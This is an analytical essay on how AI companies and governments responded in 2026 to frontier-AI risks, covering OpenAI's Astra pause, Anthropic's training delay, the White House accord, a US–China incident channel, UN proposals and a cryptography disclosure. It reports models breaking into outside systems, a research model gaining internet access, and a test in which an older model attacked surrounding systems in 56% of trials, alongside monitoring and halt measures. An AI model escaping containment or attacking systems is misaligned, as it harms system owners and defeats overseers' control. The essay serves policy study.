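| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of new security rules | OpenAI, under its own policy | About a day |
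| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI, by its own choice | Pause lasts 11 days |
| 23 September | Scientists and company leaders brief the UN Security Council | Members disagree about a global regulator | Nobody | No agreement at the meeting |
| Late September | The summer's incidents | The United States announces an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China | Neither country has to restrict AI | About two months |
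| 29 September | The summer's incidents | Six companies sign the White House accord | Nobody legally | About two months |
| By October | Risks from frontier AI in general | Finland, Norway and more than 20 other states propose an international agency | Nobody | Still a proposal |
| 13 October | The summer's incidents | About 400 scientists ask for an oversight body | Nobody | Still a proposal |
| 30 November | Fast progress, with no single incident | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Anthropic, by its own choice | 11 weeks after its chief executive called for slower progress |
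| 30 November | AI may soon improve itself without human direction | Britain proposes a "Manchester Compact" | Nobody | Talks planned for 2027 |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI disclose weaknesses in cryptography | Both withhold their methods and bring forward their move to newer standards | The two companies, by their own choice | Governments told before the public |

### OpenAI stops part of its work

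On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

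OpenAI partially paused work on the model while it was still unsure whether the model met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did. If it had waited for that conclusion, the work would have continued under weaker controls for another 25 days. So a company can act before it is sure, at least when the response is a partial pause that the company can lift on its own.

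The Astra finding was only one reason for slowing down. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is mistaken. OpenAI can set this deadline because it owns both the model and the computers running it, whereas two rival companies would need longer just to agree on what the monitors had found.

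OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It had built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model would attack surrounding systems when its assigned task was too hard. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. But on 20 September OpenAI had to pause again after a research model gained limited internet access, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Astra's good results had shown little about whether the research environment could contain other models. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

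These responses look fast partly because they are measured from the break-in or the test result. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The response took months if measured from those warnings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face breach the first one he had experienced "viscerally", Axios reported. Donors to Somalia in 2011 likewise waited until the disaster was obvious. The Astra pause is better evidence that a company can act before harm occurs, although OpenAI decided on it just weeks after an embarrassing break-in.

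Anthropic did not join the pause in August. Four days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, it had published a 186-page report arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but the *Coordinated Pausing* scheme would have required it to stop related work because a rival's model had failed.

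Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that "pacing" need not mean a fixed delay, as long as developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Toner's standard might be enough for a company deciding about its own model, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too needs what Adler asked for, because it can't see how much time the other company is taking.

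### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's position changed in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

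On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

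The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). On that estimate, each day of delay to the training run postpones those capabilities by one to two hours. The gain is small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can still improve their methods, run smaller experiments and use existing models to help, so much of the progress towards the next model is not held up until January.

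The six weeks could still be more useful to Anthropic than a delay of two or three days suggests. The company wants to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, and it is safer to do this before training a more capable model, even if that model arrives almost on schedule. The delay is nearly useless to governments hoping to gain time to negotiate. A treaty that took a year to negotiate would need more than a hundred such delays, assuming their effects added up.

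Anthropic made another commitment in the same announcement that may matter more. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a take-off would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that rule started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would gain about two months before the full automation of AI research and three and a half to five months before nearly all white-collar work could be automated. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a rule on how companies use new models can gain more time than a longer delay to one training run, because it slows the process by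 which each model helps to build the next.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check either measure. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. It had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, so the November announcement looks less like a response to new evidence. The filing also makes the delay more credible, as the post acknowledges, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to confirm the dates if they have enough access and are free to report them.

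Competition limits how far a single company could extend such measures. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and much closer to each other, so rivals would probably pass Anthropic if it stopped for a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

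In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and says authoritarian states must not build AI first. He prefers laws that slow development and let the government block dangerous training. Either a halt or a slowdown needs more than one company to take part. At the United Nations in September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary but called the risks "bigger than any one company", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

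### What six companies signed

Employees of AI companies had asked for joint action before their leaders did. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. The signatories did not have to agree on when to use those tools.

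The government's answer in September was much more modest. On the 29th, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is now the Trump administration's official term for AI in general.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

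- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

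The agreement covers monitoring but sets no capability threshold or rule about when to pause. An auditor who finds a serious problem reports to the company's own board. The agreement added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to admit outside evaluators, but it could do more at the other signatories if they keep to it. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

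Voluntary arrangements can lead to binding rules. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a diplomacy platform on AI safety, recalls that the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer gave countries common definitions and a forum for comparing data but set no limits on chemicals. Seven weeks later researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole, and within about two years governments agreed to the binding Montreal Protocol. The White House accord also leaves room for later laws, but it is between one government and companies based in its country, whereas the ozone talks already included the governments that would have to make the rules.

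### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September, American and Chinese officials discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, Arab News reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. After the summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei, who had called for coordination with China, applauded the channel, which he called a hotline.

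The channel between the two countries is probably the clearest gain in international coordination in 2026. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a power company in the other, officials can explain what happened before anyone mistakes it for a deliberate attack. The channel could also give both governments earlier warning. But neither country has agreed to stop a training run after a report, and a government could still keep quiet about an incident that embarrassed it.

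Trump and Xi talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The two countries had made a narrow promise of this kind before, in November 2024, when they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Neither had to give up a commercial advantage to do so, and the same would be true of most of what they discussed in Shenzhen.

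### Proposals without enough support

The UN Security Council had held meetings on AI in 2023 and 2024, but the one on 23 September 2026 came after a summer of real incidents. Altman, Amodei, Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue and Yoshua Bengio spoke. Bengio told the members that no country could contain the danger alone.

The speakers at the UN meeting agreed on a good deal. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman asked for common standards for measuring AI's abilities and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Delangue was more wary of restriction.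 He wanted better disclosure of incidents, but said the greatest risk was that a few companies and countries would hold most of the power over AI, and defended open-source models as a remedy.

Governments were more divided than the companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the United States opposed a global regulatory body and wanted to limit cooperation to sharing best practices. China's ambassador called for stronger rules and emergency response mechanisms. Britain's foreign secretary told the UN Security Council that governments could not "outsource to private companies" the duty to protect people, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The day before, Trump had rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Without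 American support, a world agency would have no authority over the companies that build most of the leading models.

Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed such an agency anyway. They want common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, and independent evaluations. The agency would set standards and coordinate a collective response when an AI system crossed a dangerous capability threshold. No other current proposal comes as close to coordinated intervention with an agreed trigger. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, supports the plan but would add compulsory risk registers and an emergency mechanism. The article also criticises the Security Council meeting for hearing mostly from industry and for leaving out jobs, inequality and mental health.

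The same writer argues that governments can move fast when they want to, citing the creation of the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. Those examples show that drafting rules for a new institution does not have to take years. But powerful countries wanted those institutions, and the most powerful country in AI does not want this one, so the examples are less encouraging for AI.

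On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for something more limited, an international body that would oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of significant incidents, which it would eventually publish. They wrote that developers should at first cut such models off from outside networks, and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes the letter and notes that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. By November OpenAI had cut its frontier training off from the live internet, but it did so after its own containment had failed, and no outside authority requires it to continue.

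Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the latest proposal on 30 November. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, the compact is more likely to involve the right countries than a treaty among smaller states, though both could also weaken it. Even an agreement by the middle of 2027 would come a year after the break-in at Hugging Face.

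### The cryptography warning

A warning on 5 December led to something closer to a coordinated response. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect America's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

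Government agencies had begun to act before the public knew why. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up the same move. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Two competing companies and two governments handled this dangerous finding in compatible ways without a treaty.

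One reason is that, as with the ozone chemicals, a replacement already existed. Whoever switches also gets most of the benefit. A bank that adopts stronger cryptography protects its connections to any system that supports the new method, even if a rival bank does nothing. An AI developer that pauses does not get this kind of protection if its rivals continue.

The finding was also much harder to dispute because it was mathematical. A specialist can check whether an attack on an algorithm works, so the British agency could confirm the finding without relying on the companies' judgement. Testers who suspect that a model might escape control can rarely offer such proof. Only a few people had to cooperate, and most of them were in two allied countries with long experience of keeping vulnerabilities secret until someone can fix them.

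Withholding the methods required the most mutual restraint. If both companies found the same weakness, either could have undone the other's caution by publishing it. But neither had much to gain from doing so, since a published attack on internet security would bring little revenue and a lot of trouble.

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had made a more demanding request, asking both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. It is less clear whether they complied. Their statement announced no pause, though they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one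 country or a few laboratories. Companies make nearly the same argument against pausing frontier AI development on their own.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because organisations that do not know which algorithms are weak cannot tell which systems to fix first and have to trust the companies and agencies that do know. Bitcoin's price fell sharply on the news, although the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. It is too early to tell how many banks and hospitals will speed up their own move.

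### Joint action or separate action

People who oppose binding rules can point to a respectable record. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within about a day of its finding. About two months after the Hugging Face break-in, six companies signed an accord and the United States announced an incident channel with China. A treaty that made companies wait for an international committee might have slowed some of these responses.

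The less favourable reading is that each company or government did only what it would have done anyway. OpenAI had to secure its own systems whatever its competitors did, and restraint could also help it keep staff. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. Anthropic set the length of its own delay, and its shares rose by almost 16% on the day the delay was announced, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The measures may still have been sincere, but they are weak evidence of what a company would do if slowing down were plainly against its interests.

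This second reading fits the record better for the most burdensome measures. Every pause in the table covered one company's work and either ended when that company was satisfied or will end when it is. The incident channel is different because neither country could have created it alone, but it only carries information. Governments and companies cooperated where they could share facts or protect themselves without giving up much, but they did not agree to stop anything together.

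Companies influenced one another. Altman promised to admit evaluators after Amodei had, and after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reported that its own models had breached outside systems. Amodei calls this imitation a "race to the top" and says it works partly because recruits tell other companies which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Imitation can spread practices that help a company hire people or reassure customers, but it is less likely to spread a long halt, because a company that refuses to halt while others do gains the most.

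The record of 2026 contains no clear example of a developer halting work because a rival's model had failed a test. The companies that signed the accord could start with an easier commitment. When one of them reports a Critical finding, the others would have to test their own models for the same ability within, say, two weeks and give the results to an outside evaluator. If they refused, there would be little reason to expect them to honour a shared pause.
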